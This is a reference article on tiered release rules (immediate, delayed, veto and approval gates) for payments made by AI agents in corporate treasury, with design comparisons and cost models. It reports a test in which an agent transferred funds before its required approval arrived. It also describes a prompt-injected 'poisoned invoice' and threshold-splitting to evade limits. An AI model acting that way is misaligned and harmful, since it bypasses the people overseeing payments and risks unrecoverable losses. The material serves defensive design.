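# Execution tiers for automated financial actions: immediate, delayed and veto-based release

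## What execution tiers are and what happens when nobody answers

An execution tier is a group of financial actions that share one rule for when they execute and on whose authority. Companies set up tiers when they let software move money without a person entering each payment. Increasingly, that software is an AI agent, a language model that can read documents, plan several steps and call tools such as a bank's payment interface. Small or routine payments normally go out immediately. Others wait for a fixed time or for someone's decision, so that a person has a chance to stop a bad payment without reviewing every good one.

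Corporate treasury, the department that manages a company's cash, is an obvious place for such a system. Treasury pays suppliers and staff, moves money between the company's accounts and currencies, invests spare cash, borrows when there is too little, and makes sure that the right account holds enough when a bill falls due. Most of its payments are routine and repeat from month to month, but a few are large enough that a mistake would hurt the company. Holding back every payment would not work, because an unpaid supplier may stop shipping.

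### One payment under four rules

Suppose at 4 p.m. on a Friday a treasury agent reads a $50,000 invoice from a supplier the company has never paid, and prepares the payment instruction. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a protocol for proving who may authorise a transaction, describes a nearly identical case. Its agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor on its own, but two people must approve a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. Other companies could choose different rules for the same instruction.

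In the immediate tier, the instruction reaches the bank within seconds. The system may send the treasurer a notice, but by the time she reads it, the money has left.

In the delayed tier, an instruction waits in a queue for a review window of, say, four hours. If it enters the queue at 4 p.m., it executes automatically at 8 p.m. unless someone has cancelled it. Anyone with access to the queue can review the instruction, but nobody is assigned to do so.

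The veto tier has the same four hours, but the treasurer and the financial controller each receive a request to decide. An objection from either stops the payment. If neither answers, it goes out at 8 p.m.

An approval gate sends the same request to the same two people, but the $50,000 stays in the account unless they approve the payment by 8 p.m.

| Rule | Does a named person get a request to decide? | Effect of silence |
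|---|---|---|
| Immediate tier | No | Executes at once |
| Delayed tier | No | Executes when the window closes |
| Veto tier | Yes | Executes when the window closes |
| Approval gate | Yes | Blocks |
| Flat prohibition | No | Blocks |

Apart from the length of the wait, the rules differ in whether a person has to decide and what happens if nobody answers. The immediate tier is a delayed tier with a window of zero. The delayed and veto tiers both use a timer and a cancel button, and differ only in who is responsible for stopping a payment. A reviewer who ignores a request in the veto tier can later be held accountable, whereas no particular person is at fault when a bad payment leaves the delayed tier.

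The veto tier is hard to study because a reviewer who checked the invoice and found nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who never opened the message: no objection, executed at 8 p.m. An approval gate does record a yes, though the reviewer may have given it carelessly.

People use the label "veto-required" loosely. Literally, it describes an action that goes ahead unless a reviewer vetoes it, but it can also mean the opposite default, where the action cannot go ahead until a reviewer agrees. Many designs for AI agents require approval at the highest tier and have no veto tier. WAIaaS, an open-source wallet for AI agents, sorts transactions by dollar value into tiers named INSTANT, NOTIFY, DELAY and APPROVAL, and the APPROVAL tier requires the owner's explicit consent. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, requires a person to confirm any action that fails a policy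 check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general textbook, lists sending money and deleting data among the actions on which an agent must wait for approval. The delayed tier does appear in products such as Bitnob, whose *Create Policy* page offers "delay" and "require approval" as separate settings.

At least one scholarly scheme also omits the veto tier. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes four levels of delegated authority, in which an agent may assist, recommend, act with approval or act autonomously. An agent that acts unless somebody objects falls between the last two levels. As a result, published figures on "human approval" of agents' actions mostly describe gates and should be applied to a veto tier only with care.

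### The default on silence

Banks have long needed a default for when a customer does not answer. Under a service called positive pay, a company tells its bank which cheques it has written, the bank compares them with the cheques that arrive for payment, and the company decides what to do about any mismatch before a cutoff time. In the reverse version, the company reviews the arriving cheques itself. The default applies when the company misses the cutoff.

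Banks differ in what they do when a customer misses the deadline to decide on a payment. Under NBH Bank's *Reverse Positive Pay Exception Procedures* (2025), customers have from 8:30 a.m. to noon to decide, and the bank pays every cheque they have not decided on, so this is effectively a veto tier. HBT Bank's *Decisioning Positive Pay Exceptions* sets the same noon deadline, after an alert at about 5 a.m., but the bank returns anything left undecided, as an approval gate would. Under Old National's *Small Business Check Positive Pay*, the bank sets the default to pay or return for each business. According to CBNA's *What if I miss the cutoff time for Positive Pay*, the bank returns undecided cheques and undecided debits on the ACH network (the American system for batched bank transfers), but lets undecided ACH credits through. Debits take money out of an account and credits normally bring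 it in, so this default blocks the items on which a customer could lose money.

When nobody answers, a veto tier can release a harmful payment, while an approval gate can stall a good one. Suppose 1,000 payments are under review, 10 of them harmful, and reviewers judge correctly whenever they answer but leave one request in ten unanswered. A veto tier releases all 990 good payments on time, along with one harmful payment on average. An approval gate stops all the harmful payments but stalls about 99 good ones. Which is worse depends on what a stalled payment costs and how much money one harmful payment can lose. The example assumes that reviewers are no more likely to be away when a harmful payment comes up. An attacker can break that assumption by choosing Friday evening, when reviewers are less likely to answer, which helps him in a veto tier but not behind an approval gate.

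Software for AI agents usually blocks an action if nobody answers the approval request. Under Fireblocks' *Approval and signing notification expiration* rules, a digital-asset transaction that needs authorisation fails if nobody gives it within a set time, two hours by default. *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording and controlling what agents do, treats a timeout on a held action as a rejection. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation choose whether a timeout terminates the action or leaves it on hold. The exception is automatic approval, which PolicyLayer, a company that sells spending controls for agents, mentions as a permissive option in its glossary entry *What is a Transaction Approval Flow?* The entry also says that most flows default to denial, which is consistent with the other designs, but it gives no count.

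### Maker-checker control

The approval gate is much older than AI agents. In maker-checker control, one person (the maker) enters a payment and a second (the checker) releases it. Citibank's *Why Dual Approval Matters* describes this arrangement for its corporate customers. Both people must meet the same level of authentication, and high-value or sensitive transactions can have up to nine levels of approval. Treasury software for banks has the control built in. Oracle, for example, documents a system in which a second user with the right permissions must authorise every operation.

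Requiring a second approver helps because one person is easier to fool than two. Citigroup explains to its clients that a fraudster may trick an employee by email or telephone, but a second person still reviews the transaction if the system enforces a checker. Enforcement matters because staff in a hurry may skip a policy that only tells them to ask a colleague, whereas they can't bypass a payment system that requires a second signature before release.

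When an AI agent takes the maker's place, the human becomes the checker. In *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement*, an individual's working draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, Das (2026) calls maker-checker "the correct industrial instinct" but observes that it is slow and that companies adopt agents to skip the approval queue. The delayed and veto tiers attempt a compromise by giving the human a chance to check an action without requiring the check.

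### Settlement finality

All of this matters more because companies can't always recall a bad payment. The sender loses that ability at a point called settlement finality. CPMI, the committee of central banks that oversees standards for payment systems, defines final settlement in *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer, and adds that it is "a legally defined moment".

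That moment comes at very different times on different payment systems. According to Spark's *Payment Finality*, a vendor's glossary entry, a merchant can lose a card payment to a chargeback for up to 120 days, and longer in some categories, while a wire over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's large-value system, is final as soon as it settles. Instant payments also make ordinary transfers final immediately. FedNow settles payments one by one around the clock, and recipients have full use of the money immediately, according to the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026). If the sender typed the wrong account number, nobody can guarantee recovery, according to Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account*.

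The payment system and the tier for the $50,000 invoice are therefore best chosen together. A card payment can be disputed for months, so an immediate tier risks comparatively little. With FedNow, the only review window is the one in the company's own software, and once it closes the company depends on the recipient's goodwill or the police to get the money back. Das likewise describes reversal after the payment posts as "a business process, not a protocol rollback".

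### Three sources of harm

A wait helps against some kinds of bad payment more than others, and it matters who or what has gone wrong.

In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks in a simulated bank, an agent running on Google's Gemini had to obtain a manager's approval before releasing funds from a reserve. It got approval for $43,650, then found evidence that the right sum was $51,800 and filed a new request. It read that request, which was still pending, and 85 seconds later transferred the $51,800 anyway. The manager approved the larger sum three minutes and eleven seconds after the transfer. The agent scored zero even though the amount was right, because the task required approval first. In another attempt at the same task, Gemini waited for the approval and received full marks. Two attempts are too few to show how often agents make this mistake. But the simulated bank accepted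 a transfer that its own rules forbade, so the approval requirement was only an instruction to the agent. A payment system that enforced the requirement would have refused the transfer, and a five-minute hold would have delayed it until after the manager approved.

The case also shows that an approval must apply to one exact payment. In *Provable Authority*, both approvers approve the same digest, a short code computed from the payment's details that changes if anyone alters the amount or the payee. The system checks its policy again before releasing the money, and the approval does not change the agent's own spending limit.

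An attacker can also redirect a properly working agent by hiding instructions in a document it has to read, a technique known as prompt injection. Das gives the example of a poisoned invoice that leads an agent to pay the usual amount to a new beneficiary, or a new amount to the usual beneficiary. The payment passes identity checks because the agent's login and permissions are valid. This is harder for a reviewer to catch than an ordinary mistake, because the explanation attached to the payment may come from the manipulated agent and will sound reasonable. A four-hour delay helps only if the reviewer uses it to check something other than the agent's explanation, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.

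Finally, a thief may bypass the agent by stealing credentials. With an employee's session or an access key, the thief can submit payments directly, at any hour and as fast as the interface accepts them. Whether a tier stops the thief depends on what else the credentials allow. If they also allow the thief to approve payments, shorten the window or raise the threshold, the thief can switch off the tier. Designs therefore separate these powers. WAIaaS gives the agent, the owner of the funds and the operator of the software three different kinds of login, and *AESP* requires biometric proof from a person at the device before a critical policy change.

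### What the evidence has to settle

Delayed and veto tiers work only if the review window is longer than the time someone needs to notice the harm and stop it, and if someone uses the window. If a treasurer learns of a false invoice when the real supplier complains three weeks later, a four-hour window is as useless as a four-minute one. If a monitoring system flags the payment within a minute, four hours is ample, provided that containment time, the interval between detecting a harmful action and stopping it, is also short. The natural measure of use is the intervention rate, the share of actions under review that reviewers stop or change. A low rate is ambiguous by itself, because it may mean that nearly all the payments were good or that nobody looked. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many bad payments went through.

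## How tiered systems are built for AI agents that move money

A tiered system puts a separate program between the AI agent and the bank. The agent proposes a payment, and the program, which holds the bank login or signing key, assigns the payment to a tier and then releases or refuses it. If the agent could reach the bank another way, it could bypass the tiers.

### From proposal to release

Each published design covers part of this work. Together, they give a sequence of nine steps. The table applies these steps to the $50,000 invoice, assuming that the company uses a veto tier with a four-hour window.

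| Time | Step | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | Fix the action | Writes down the payee, account number, amount, currency and invoice number, and computes a digest of them |
| 4 p.m. | Apply the rules | Checks that the agent may make this kind of payment at all |
| 4 p.m. | Assign a tier | Finds a new payee and a large amount, and chooses the veto tier |
| 4 p.m. | Queue | Stores the payment with a release time of 8 p.m. and sets aside $50,000 of the day's limit |
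| 4 p.m. | Notify | Sends the stored details to the treasurer and the financial controller |
| 4 to 8 p.m. | Decide | Accepts an objection from either of them |
| 8 p.m. | Check again | Confirms that the details, rules and limits still permit the payment |
| 8 p.m. | Execute | Sends the stored payment to the bank, once |
| 8 p.m. | Log | Records the proposal, the rules applied, the reviewers' answers and the bank's reply |

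The automatic steps take almost no time. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control program for AI agents and reports that a prototype on a single workstation took a median of 2.24 milliseconds per decision, which covers fixing the action, evaluating the rules and recording the result. Nearly all the delay in a tier therefore comes from the window the company chooses.

Faramesh permits, defers or denies each proposed action. A permitted action executes immediately, and a deferred action waits for a person's approval. A delayed or veto tier would need a fourth outcome, in which Faramesh holds the payment and permits it when a timer runs out.

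When something breaks, Faramesh denies or defers the action. It did so in all 200 of Fatmi's tests with a timeout or an activated kill switch. Stopping an action after a failure is harder in a veto tier, because the action goes ahead whether the reviewer has no objection or never received the notice. One remedy is to start the four-hour wait only when the messaging service confirms delivery.

### Why the rules run outside the model

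Nothing forces a language model to follow payment rules written into its prompt, as the early transfer in *Bank-World* showed. Prompt injection makes the problem worse, since the company's rules and the attacker's text reach the model through the same channel. A separate program that checks the amount against a limit and the account number against a list doesn't interpret the invoice's wording, so the wording can't change the result.

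Waveguide's *Approvals & policies*, the documentation for a commercial agent product, describes a check that runs in an egress proxy, a program that handles the agent's outgoing traffic. For payments, the proxy requires a signed, single-use token that only a person can create, by clicking Approve. Ordinary code also helps auditors. In Faramesh, the same action under the same rules and system state always gets the same decision, so an auditor can rerun an old decision and compare the results.

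All of this assumes that the agent has no other way to move money. In Fatmi's tests, the component that carries out actions rejected all 10,000 attempts to call it directly without a permit. But Fatmi also reports a "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by the paper's definition means that about 7 in 10,000 attempts executed without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes these to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests. They are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the system as non-bypassable, and in a payment system each one could be a lost payment.

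Installation can also undo the separation between agent and operator. WAIaaS relies on separate logins, but its documentation describes a setup in which the agent installs the wallet itself. The software then generates the operator's master password and saves it in a file on the same machine. Until a person changes the password and deletes the file, an agent that can read the file can act as the operator and set the spending rules.

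### Binding an approval to one exact payment

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes EBL-Core, a specification that ties an approval to one exact payment, as *Provable Authority* does with its digest. A payment is ready for a decision only when every detail that affects it has one fixed value. "Pay whichever of these three suppliers is cheapest" is not ready, because the agent would still be choosing after the approval. Changing any of these details later, such as the recipient, creates a different payment that needs a new decision.

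Leaving out the terms for time and context, EBL-Core allows a payment x only if

Bound(I, x) and Permit_K(x) and Permit_P(x) and every required piece of evidence is VALID.

Here I is a structured record of what the person asked for, and Bound means that x stays within it. K is the root policy, which might hold company-wide rules such as a ban on certain countries. P is the operational policy, which might hold the treasury team's own limits. The operational policy can add restrictions but can't remove any from the root policy, so the payments allowed under both are always a subset of those allowed under the root policy alone:

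Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅).

Evidence might be a purchase order or a record of a phone call to the supplier. The program refuses the payment if the evidence is unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with other evidence.

A positive decision can then support a grant, which is permission to execute that one payment once. The grant starts as issued and ends as consumed, expired or revoked, after which it cannot become active again. In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. They also ran 100 trials in which attempts to use and revoke a grant competed, and all ended in a valid final state.

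These races matter for a review window. If the controller presses cancel at 7:59:59, the cancellation and the release may reach the program at nearly the same moment. EBL-Core requires a single order of events, so that the first one recorded takes effect and the system never shows "cancelled" for a payment that has left. The tests used an in-memory store and a simulated effect, so a real bank connection could fail in ways they did not cover. Wu and colleagues claim only that the specification can run.

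The same payment can reach the program in slightly different forms, for instance with its fields in another order, which complicates exact matching. Faramesh converts each proposal to a standard form before computing the digest, and executes only one proposal per digest. When Fatmi sent it a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers, it never executed the action twice. But this month's rent and next month's have the same payee and amount, so unless the details include an invoice number or a due date, a system of this kind would treat the second payment as a duplicate and not make it.

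Binding also doesn't protect against an invoice that was false from the start, because the treasurer then approves exactly the payment the fraudster wanted. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that EBL-Core does not establish that the evidence is true or that the recorded intent matches what the person meant.

### Checking again when the window closes

The facts behind a decision can change while a payment waits. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved and queued. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit. A queue that treats the order as already approved would execute it under the old limit.

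Shajari's remedy is a version number, called an epoch, that increases whenever the agent's effective authority changes. In this example, the order carries epoch 41 but the current epoch is 42, so the last checkpoint before the market rejects it. The agent's authority shrank because the evidence supporting it changed, so a system that checked only for policy edits would have missed the change. Shajari tested the mechanism in one trading setup with a simulated broker.

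EBL-Core is stricter and requires the policy versions, evidence and recorded context at release to be identical to those at the time of the decision. That works well if release follows within seconds, but over a four-hour window it could cancel many good payments. For example, if the context includes the account balance, any other payment from the account changes it. Shajari's epoch changes only when the agent's authority does, which suits long windows better, but it relies on the system being able to identify which facts that authority depends on. Under either design, the check and the release should happen as one indivisible step so that nothing can change between them.

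If ten requests arrive together and the system checks each against the day's spending limit before any payment has gone out, all ten can pass even if their total exceeds the limit. PolicyLayer avoids this by reserving the amount as soon as it allows a payment. It then issues a token that expires after 60 seconds and checks before release that nobody has altered the transaction. That token would expire during a four-hour window, so a delayed payment would need its token at the end of the wait. The reservation has to last the whole window, and the program has to return the amount to the limit if someone cancels the payment.

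The last step is to log the decision. Each record in Faramesh contains the payment's digest, the policy version, a digest of the system's state, the decision, the time and a hash of the previous record. Because of that hash, altering an entry later breaks the chain from that point on. A proposed standard for agent wallets, published by Ethereum Improvement Proposals, also includes a hash-chained log. For a veto tier, the log would also have to show when each reviewer opened the request, because otherwise nobody could later check whether the review was real.

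### The WAIaaS configuration

A complete set of tier settings appears in Wallet Guy, in *4-Tier Security Model*, a post promoting WAIaaS.

| Payment | Tier | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | INSTANT | Executes at once, without a notice |
| Over $100, up to $500 | NOTIFY | Executes at once, with a notice to the owner |
| Over $500, up to $2,000 | DELAY | Executes after 900 seconds (15 minutes) unless someone cancels |
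| Over $2,000 | APPROVAL | Waits for the owner's signature |

The settings also include a daily limit of $5,000. Once the agent reaches it, the program blocks payments for the rest of the day.

These tiers work well against a single mistake. If the agent reads a $150 invoice as $1,500, the payment waits 15 minutes, which gives the owner a chance to notice the error. The tiers do much less against someone who knows the thresholds. A thief with the agent's login can take the whole $5,000 in ten payments of $500. These execute immediately, so the owner is notified of each one only after the money has left. If the thief sends fifty payments of $100 instead, the owner gets no notice.

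The 15-minute window doesn't affect either case. If a is the largest payment that executes immediately and D is the daily limit, a thief can take D in about D/a payments without any of them entering the queue. The loss would still be $5,000 if the window were 15 hours, because only the daily limit bounds it.

WAIaaS offers a dry run, which reports the tier that a proposed payment would fall into without sending it. The dry run accepts the agent's own login, so anyone who steals that login can also find the thresholds easily by testing different amounts.

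An agent might also split a payment without a thief's involvement. If its $2,500 payment is waiting for approval, it might try five payments of $500 to finish its task. When WAIaaS denies a payment under its policies, the error message marks the denial as one the agent should not retry, but the model may ignore that instruction. The agent in this example might not see the message at all, because its payment is still pending.

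WAIaaS can also limit the number of payments, which helps somewhat, though the example leaves this rule out. With a maximum of four payments a day, a thief could take at most $400 a day without triggering a notice, or $2,000 without triggering a delay. A company that pays forty small invoices a day could not use that setting.

Another solution is to base the tier on the day's running total. Under the same thresholds, the first $500 payment would go out with a notice, the second would bring the total to $1,000 and wait 15 minutes, and the fifth would bring it to $2,500 and need approval. Only $500 a day could leave without a delay or approval, compared with $5,000 before. But legitimate small payments would also start to wait once the total passed $500, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a delay does.

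The loss also depends on how the system counts a day. Suppose a thief gets in at 4 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks at the account until 9 a.m. on Monday. If a $5,000 daily limit resets at midnight, the thief can take $20,000 over four calendar days. Cobo, which sells wallet software, measures its limits over rolling windows, such as the 24 hours before each payment. A rolling 24-hour limit of $5,000 would reduce the loss to $15,000. Cobo also supports windows of 7 and 30 days, and adding a seven-day limit of $10,000 would cap the loss at that amount.

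A limit has to cover all the money the agent can reach. In Ripple's wallet service, each policy applies to one asset in one wallet, so a company that wants the same limit on ten wallets has to create ten policies. An agent with access to all ten could then spend ten times the limit in one period.

WAIaaS also sorts token payments into tiers by dollar value, using prices from outside feeds. If a feed showed a tenth of a token's true price, a $5,000 payment would count as $500 and execute immediately.

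The dollar amounts in the example are tiny for a corporate treasury. The $50,000 invoice is ten times the daily limit. If a company multiplied the thresholds and the daily limit by 100, the invoice payment would execute immediately with a notice, and ten such payments would exhaust the new daily limit of $500,000. The weakness comes from the ratio between the thresholds and the limit, so scaling them together doesn't remove it.

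The post is marketing and gives no data on how customers set their limits. It lists 21 types of policy, while the project's repository lists 12, so the two describe different versions. The repository confirms the four tiers. It recommends that users configure spending limits, so a new installation may run without them.

### Criteria other than amount

A thief gains little by splitting a payment if money can go only to known payees, such as the company's own suppliers. Under Cramium Labs' *Transaction policy*, transfers to addresses on an approved list are instant, while those to a new address wait for a preset time, such as 12, 24 or 48 hours. The wait applies either to a single transfer or to the addition of the address to the list. Adding an address is the step that needs the most careful checking, because once a false supplier is on the list, every later payment to it is instant, subject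 to the amount limits.

Waveguide sorts actions mainly by whether anyone can reverse them. The agent can read data without approval, and it can save drafts as long as they are logged. Sending an email requires an approval or a standing permission, and a person must always approve payments and deletions. This is simple and strict, but a $5 payment needs the same approval as a $50,000 one, so a company with hundreds of routine payments would get little benefit from the agent.

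The origin of an instruction can also matter. Waveguide treats emails, web pages and similar inputs as untrusted, and if they influence a risky action, it requires approval even where a standing permission would otherwise allow the action. This rule directly addresses the poisoned invoice. However, an agent that pays invoices starts nearly every payment from a document somebody else sent, so applying the rule literally would mean requiring approval for almost all of them. A company would probably exempt invoices that match an existing purchase order and a known account.

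Other systems combine several signals. WaaP's *Approvals & Notifications* describes a wallet whose policy engine gives each transaction a risk level. By default, the wallet requests approval if the risk is significant or the transaction exceeds the daily limit. It blocks transactions with extreme risk. Waveguide pauses the agent after a burst of messages, activity at unusual hours or a spike in spending. This pause could catch the fifty payments of $100 that a tier based on size would miss, if it triggers before the last payment.

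A change to the limits themselves also needs a tier, although it moves no money.

### Absent reviewers and escalation

Most designs for agents block a payment if nobody answers the approval request, but the time they allow varies widely. AI Agent Assembly's *Policy Reference* sets a default of 300 seconds before a request expires, compared with two hours at Fireblocks. With a five-minute limit, a supplier payment can fail because the treasurer is in a meeting.

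Some products ask the owner to approve a payment over the limit instead of refusing it. WAIaaS blocks payments beyond the daily limit, whereas Bitkey's *What happens if I exceed my daily transfer limit* describes a bitcoin wallet that asks for approval on a separate hardware device. After that, every payment that day needs the device, however small. Cobo holds transfers above a review threshold for the owner's approval and tells the agent that approval is pending. Asking for approval allows an urgent payment to go through after the limit is reached, but blocking is safer when the owner is unreachable or can't tell a good request from a bad one.

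A veto tier could escalate by changing what happens when nobody responds. If neither the treasurer nor the controller has opened the request by 7 p.m., the program could notify a third person and turn the veto tier into an approval gate, so that the payment goes out at 8 p.m. only if somebody has at least looked at it. This would remove much of the advantage of attacking on a Friday evening, but it would also hold up some legitimate payments.

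The approver also has to be someone other than the person who initiated the payment. At CryptoProcessing, which handles cryptocurrency payments for businesses, the user who creates an over-limit withdrawal in the web portal can't approve it. But if the withdrawal arrives through the API, as an agent's would, any user with the owner role can approve it. An owner who runs the agent could therefore approve its payments, in effect acting as both maker and checker.

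Systems also have to limit how often they ask people for decisions. Waveguide limits interruptions to a handful a day and collects less urgent decisions in a daily summary. It blocks risky actions until someone approves them, so a late summary only delays those actions. In a delayed tier with a 15-minute window, payments would usually have been sent before the daily summary arrived.

### Tightening at once and loosening after a wait

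Separate logins don't fully protect the rules. In WAIaaS, approving a large payment requires the owner's cryptographic signature, which Wallet Guy points out can't be produced with server access alone. But a thief with the operator's master password could avoid the signature requirement by raising the limit below which payments are released immediately.

The standard defence is to apply changes that restrict payments immediately and delay changes that permit more of them. The delay should be at least as long as the review window that the change could remove. If payments wait 24 hours but a rule change takes effect after one hour, a thief can remove the window and have the money in an hour. If the rule change also takes 24 hours, the thief can't get the money any sooner by changing the rules, and the owner has a full day to notice the change.

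Published products implement only parts of this. Wu and colleagues describe Progent, an earlier system that controls which tools an agent may use. It uses formal logic to check whether a change only narrows the agent's permissions. If so, the change applies automatically, while an expansion needs separate approval instead of a waiting period. Waymont's *Set a transaction policy* describes a delay that applies to every update, even one that lowers a limit. Each update needs biometric approval and takes effect after 48 hours, so a customer who discovers a theft can't quickly lower the limit and has to stop the thief some other way.

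It can be difficult to tell whether a change tightens or loosens permissions. Shajari points out that two sets of permissions may not be comparable, because a change can narrow one dimension and broaden another. For example, a new policy might halve the daily limit but add a payee. The cautious course is to treat any mixed change as loosening, or to split it so that the lower limit applies immediately and the new payee is added after a delay.

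The effect of a shorter deadline also depends on what happens when reviewers don't respond. Cutting the deadline from four hours to one makes an approval gate stricter, because more payments will fail for lack of an answer. In a veto tier, the same change loosens control because reviewers have less time to object. A program that classified every shorter deadline as tightening would let a thief cut the veto window immediately.

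### Mandates signed in advance

People can also make their decision before the agent acts. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets them do this through mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two modes. If the user is present, she approves a specific cart, which produces a Cart Mandate. If she won't be present, she signs an Intent Mandate beforehand that sets conditions for the agent's purchases. A separate Payment Mandate can show the payment network that an agent was involved.

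An approved cart is close to an approval gate, since the user agrees to one particular purchase. An Intent Mandate replaces the gate with permission given in advance. On the first of the month, a treasurer might sign a mandate that lets the agent pay three electricity suppliers up to $5,000 each. The treasurer can consider these terms carefully once instead of hurrying to approve each bill. Software then checks each bill against the mandate, so nobody has to be available when it arrives.

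The drawback is that the treasurer decides without seeing the bills, so a wrong invoice that meets the mandate's conditions still gets paid. Splitting a large payment into smaller ones also works here, because a mandate that allows payments of up to $500 but sets no total doesn't limit the overall loss. Mandates therefore suit regular payments with known payees and predictable amounts. To cover the $50,000 invoice from a new supplier, the treasurer would have had to foresee the supplier, and she could then have checked the account number at the same time.

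Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, as Hua and colleagues describe it, uses a chain of signed permissions. The user signs the limits, and the agent then signs the final details of each purchase. The payment network receives the payment details and the merchant receives the checkout details, so each can check its part against the user's limits without seeing everything. Because some of the checking happens outside the company, a thief who controls the company's software but lacks the user's key would still have to stay within the limits the user signed.

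Neither protocol specifies what happens after an authorised payment goes wrong. A mandate may help in a dispute by proving that the agent had permission, but it does not return the money.

### Escrow and underwriting

Hua and colleagues propose the Agentic Risk Standard to handle the loss itself. It separates the agent's fee from the money the agent needs to do the job. A third party holds the fee in escrow and pays the agent's provider only after an evaluator accepts the result. Escrow works well for products such as reports, which the customer can inspect before paying.

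Escrow doesn't protect money that has to be released before anyone can judge the outcome. In the paper's example, a user named Andy wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The provider negotiates a $2 fee, which stays in escrow. An underwriter, who accepts the risk of loss in return for payment, charges a 20-cent premium and asks the provider to deposit $1 as collateral. The provider then receives the $10 and makes the exchange. If a covered failure occurs, the underwriter reimburses Andy's loss up to the agreed limit.

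When an assistant agent acts for a person, releasing the money requires the assistant's signature and one from either the person or the underwriter. The underwriter can take the reviewer's place, and it has a financial reason to check carefully because it pays for mistakes. A human still has to agree to the premium for each job, so a company treasury with hundreds of payments would save reviewers' time only if it could buy cover for a whole class of payments at once.

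The price depends on how well the underwriter can tell risky payments from safe ones. For their simulation, Hua and colleagues set the premium as

premium = p̂ × (1 − c) × M × (1 + λ),

where p̂ is the underwriter's estimate of the probability of failure, c the share of the money covered by collateral, M the amount and λ a margin for costs and profit. The estimate itself follows from the true probability p and the underwriter's error rates:

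p̂ = p × (1 − fn) + (1 − p) × fp.

Here fn is the rate at which the underwriter misses a bad payment and fp the rate at which it mistakes a good one for bad. Suppose one $50,000 payment in a thousand fails completely, and the underwriter misses 10% of bad payments and wrongly suspects 2% of good ones. Then p̂ is about 0.021, roughly 21 times the true probability. Without collateral or a margin, the premium would be about $1,044 against an expected loss of $50. These error rates are invented, and an underwriter with good records could correct its estimate. But when bad payments are rare, false alarms can account for most of the price, and a treasury might reasonably prefer to carry the risk itself.

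## When a delay is worth its cost

A review window costs a little on every payment it holds and saves money only on the rare harmful one. The model below, an illustration made for this reference, compares the cost with the savings. Its numbers are invented, so a company would have to replace them with its own payment data.

### The break-even formula

Take a payment that could either execute immediately or wait in a veto tier.

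| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the payment is harmful | 0.001 |
| L | Loss if a harmful payment goes out | $50,000 |
| q | Chance that someone vetoes a harmful payment in time | Unknown |
| c | Cost of delaying a good payment | $2 |
| f | Chance that someone vetoes a good payment by mistake | 0.01 |
| v | Cost of blocking a good payment | $20 |
| r | Cost of reviewing a payment | $5 |

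If the payment is harmful and someone stops it, the company keeps L, so the window saves pqL on average. Against this, the company pays r to review every payment, and each good payment costs c for the delay plus an average of fv for mistaken vetoes. The window is better than immediate execution if

pqL > (1 − p)(c + fv) + r.

With the numbers in the table, the right side is about $7.20 per payment and the left side is $50 × q. The two sides are equal at q ≈ 0.14, so the window covers its cost if reviewers stop at least about one in seven harmful payments.

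The break-even q depends heavily on the other values, so it won't always be this low. L includes only money the company can't get back. If disputing a card payment recovered 80% of the money, L would fall to $10,000 and the break-even q would rise to 0.72. With the original L, if only one payment in 10,000 were harmful, the break-even q would be 1.44. A probability can't exceed 1, so even perfect reviewers wouldn't justify the window.

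The cost of delay can also change abruptly. At 5% annual interest, holding $50,000 for four hours costs $1.14, so $2 is a reasonable estimate for an ordinary invoice. But if the delay makes the company miss a 2% discount for early payment, it costs $1,000, more than the $50 a perfect review would save on average. The agent can usually avoid this by queueing the invoice a few days before it is due.

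In a delayed tier nobody has to review the payment, so r is zero and the break-even q drops to about 0.04. Asking the treasurer and the controller to decide costs another $5, which is worthwhile if it raises q by at least 0.1.

The formula also gives the payment amount above which a delay is worthwhile. If the other costs stay the same, this threshold is about $14,400 when q is 0.5 and about $36,000 when q is 0.2. A company with less reliable reviewers should therefore have them review fewer payments, and only the larger ones, although its instinct might be to add more review.

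### Choosing the default on silence

The choice between a veto tier and an approval gate matters only for payments on which the reviewer doesn't answer.

Let a be the chance that the reviewer answers, and assume that it is the same under both rules and that the delay is too. When nobody answers, the veto tier releases the payment, which costs pL on average. The gate blocks it, which costs (1 − p)v on average. Over all payments, the gate therefore saves

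(1 − a) × [pL − (1 − p)v].

The gate is better if pL exceeds (1 − p)v. How often the reviewer answers affects how much the choice matters, but not which rule is better. The one exception is that the rules cost the same if the reviewer always answers.

If one payment in 1,000 is harmful (p = 0.001), an unanswered payment costs an average of $50 in the veto tier and $19.98 behind the gate. Averaged over all payments, the gate saves about $3 per payment if reviewers answer 90% of requests and $27 if they answer 10%. If one payment in 10,000 is harmful (p = 0.0001), an unanswered payment costs $5 in the veto tier and still about $20 behind the gate, so the veto tier saves about $15. The two cost the same when about one payment in 2,500 is harmful.

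However, at p = 0.0001 immediate execution is better than either, because the review and delay cost more than the expected loss. With these numbers, if reviewers catch 90% of harmful payments, the veto tier is the best of the three rules only when between about one payment in 6,250 and one in 2,500 is harmful. If they catch fewer than 36%, the veto tier is never the best.

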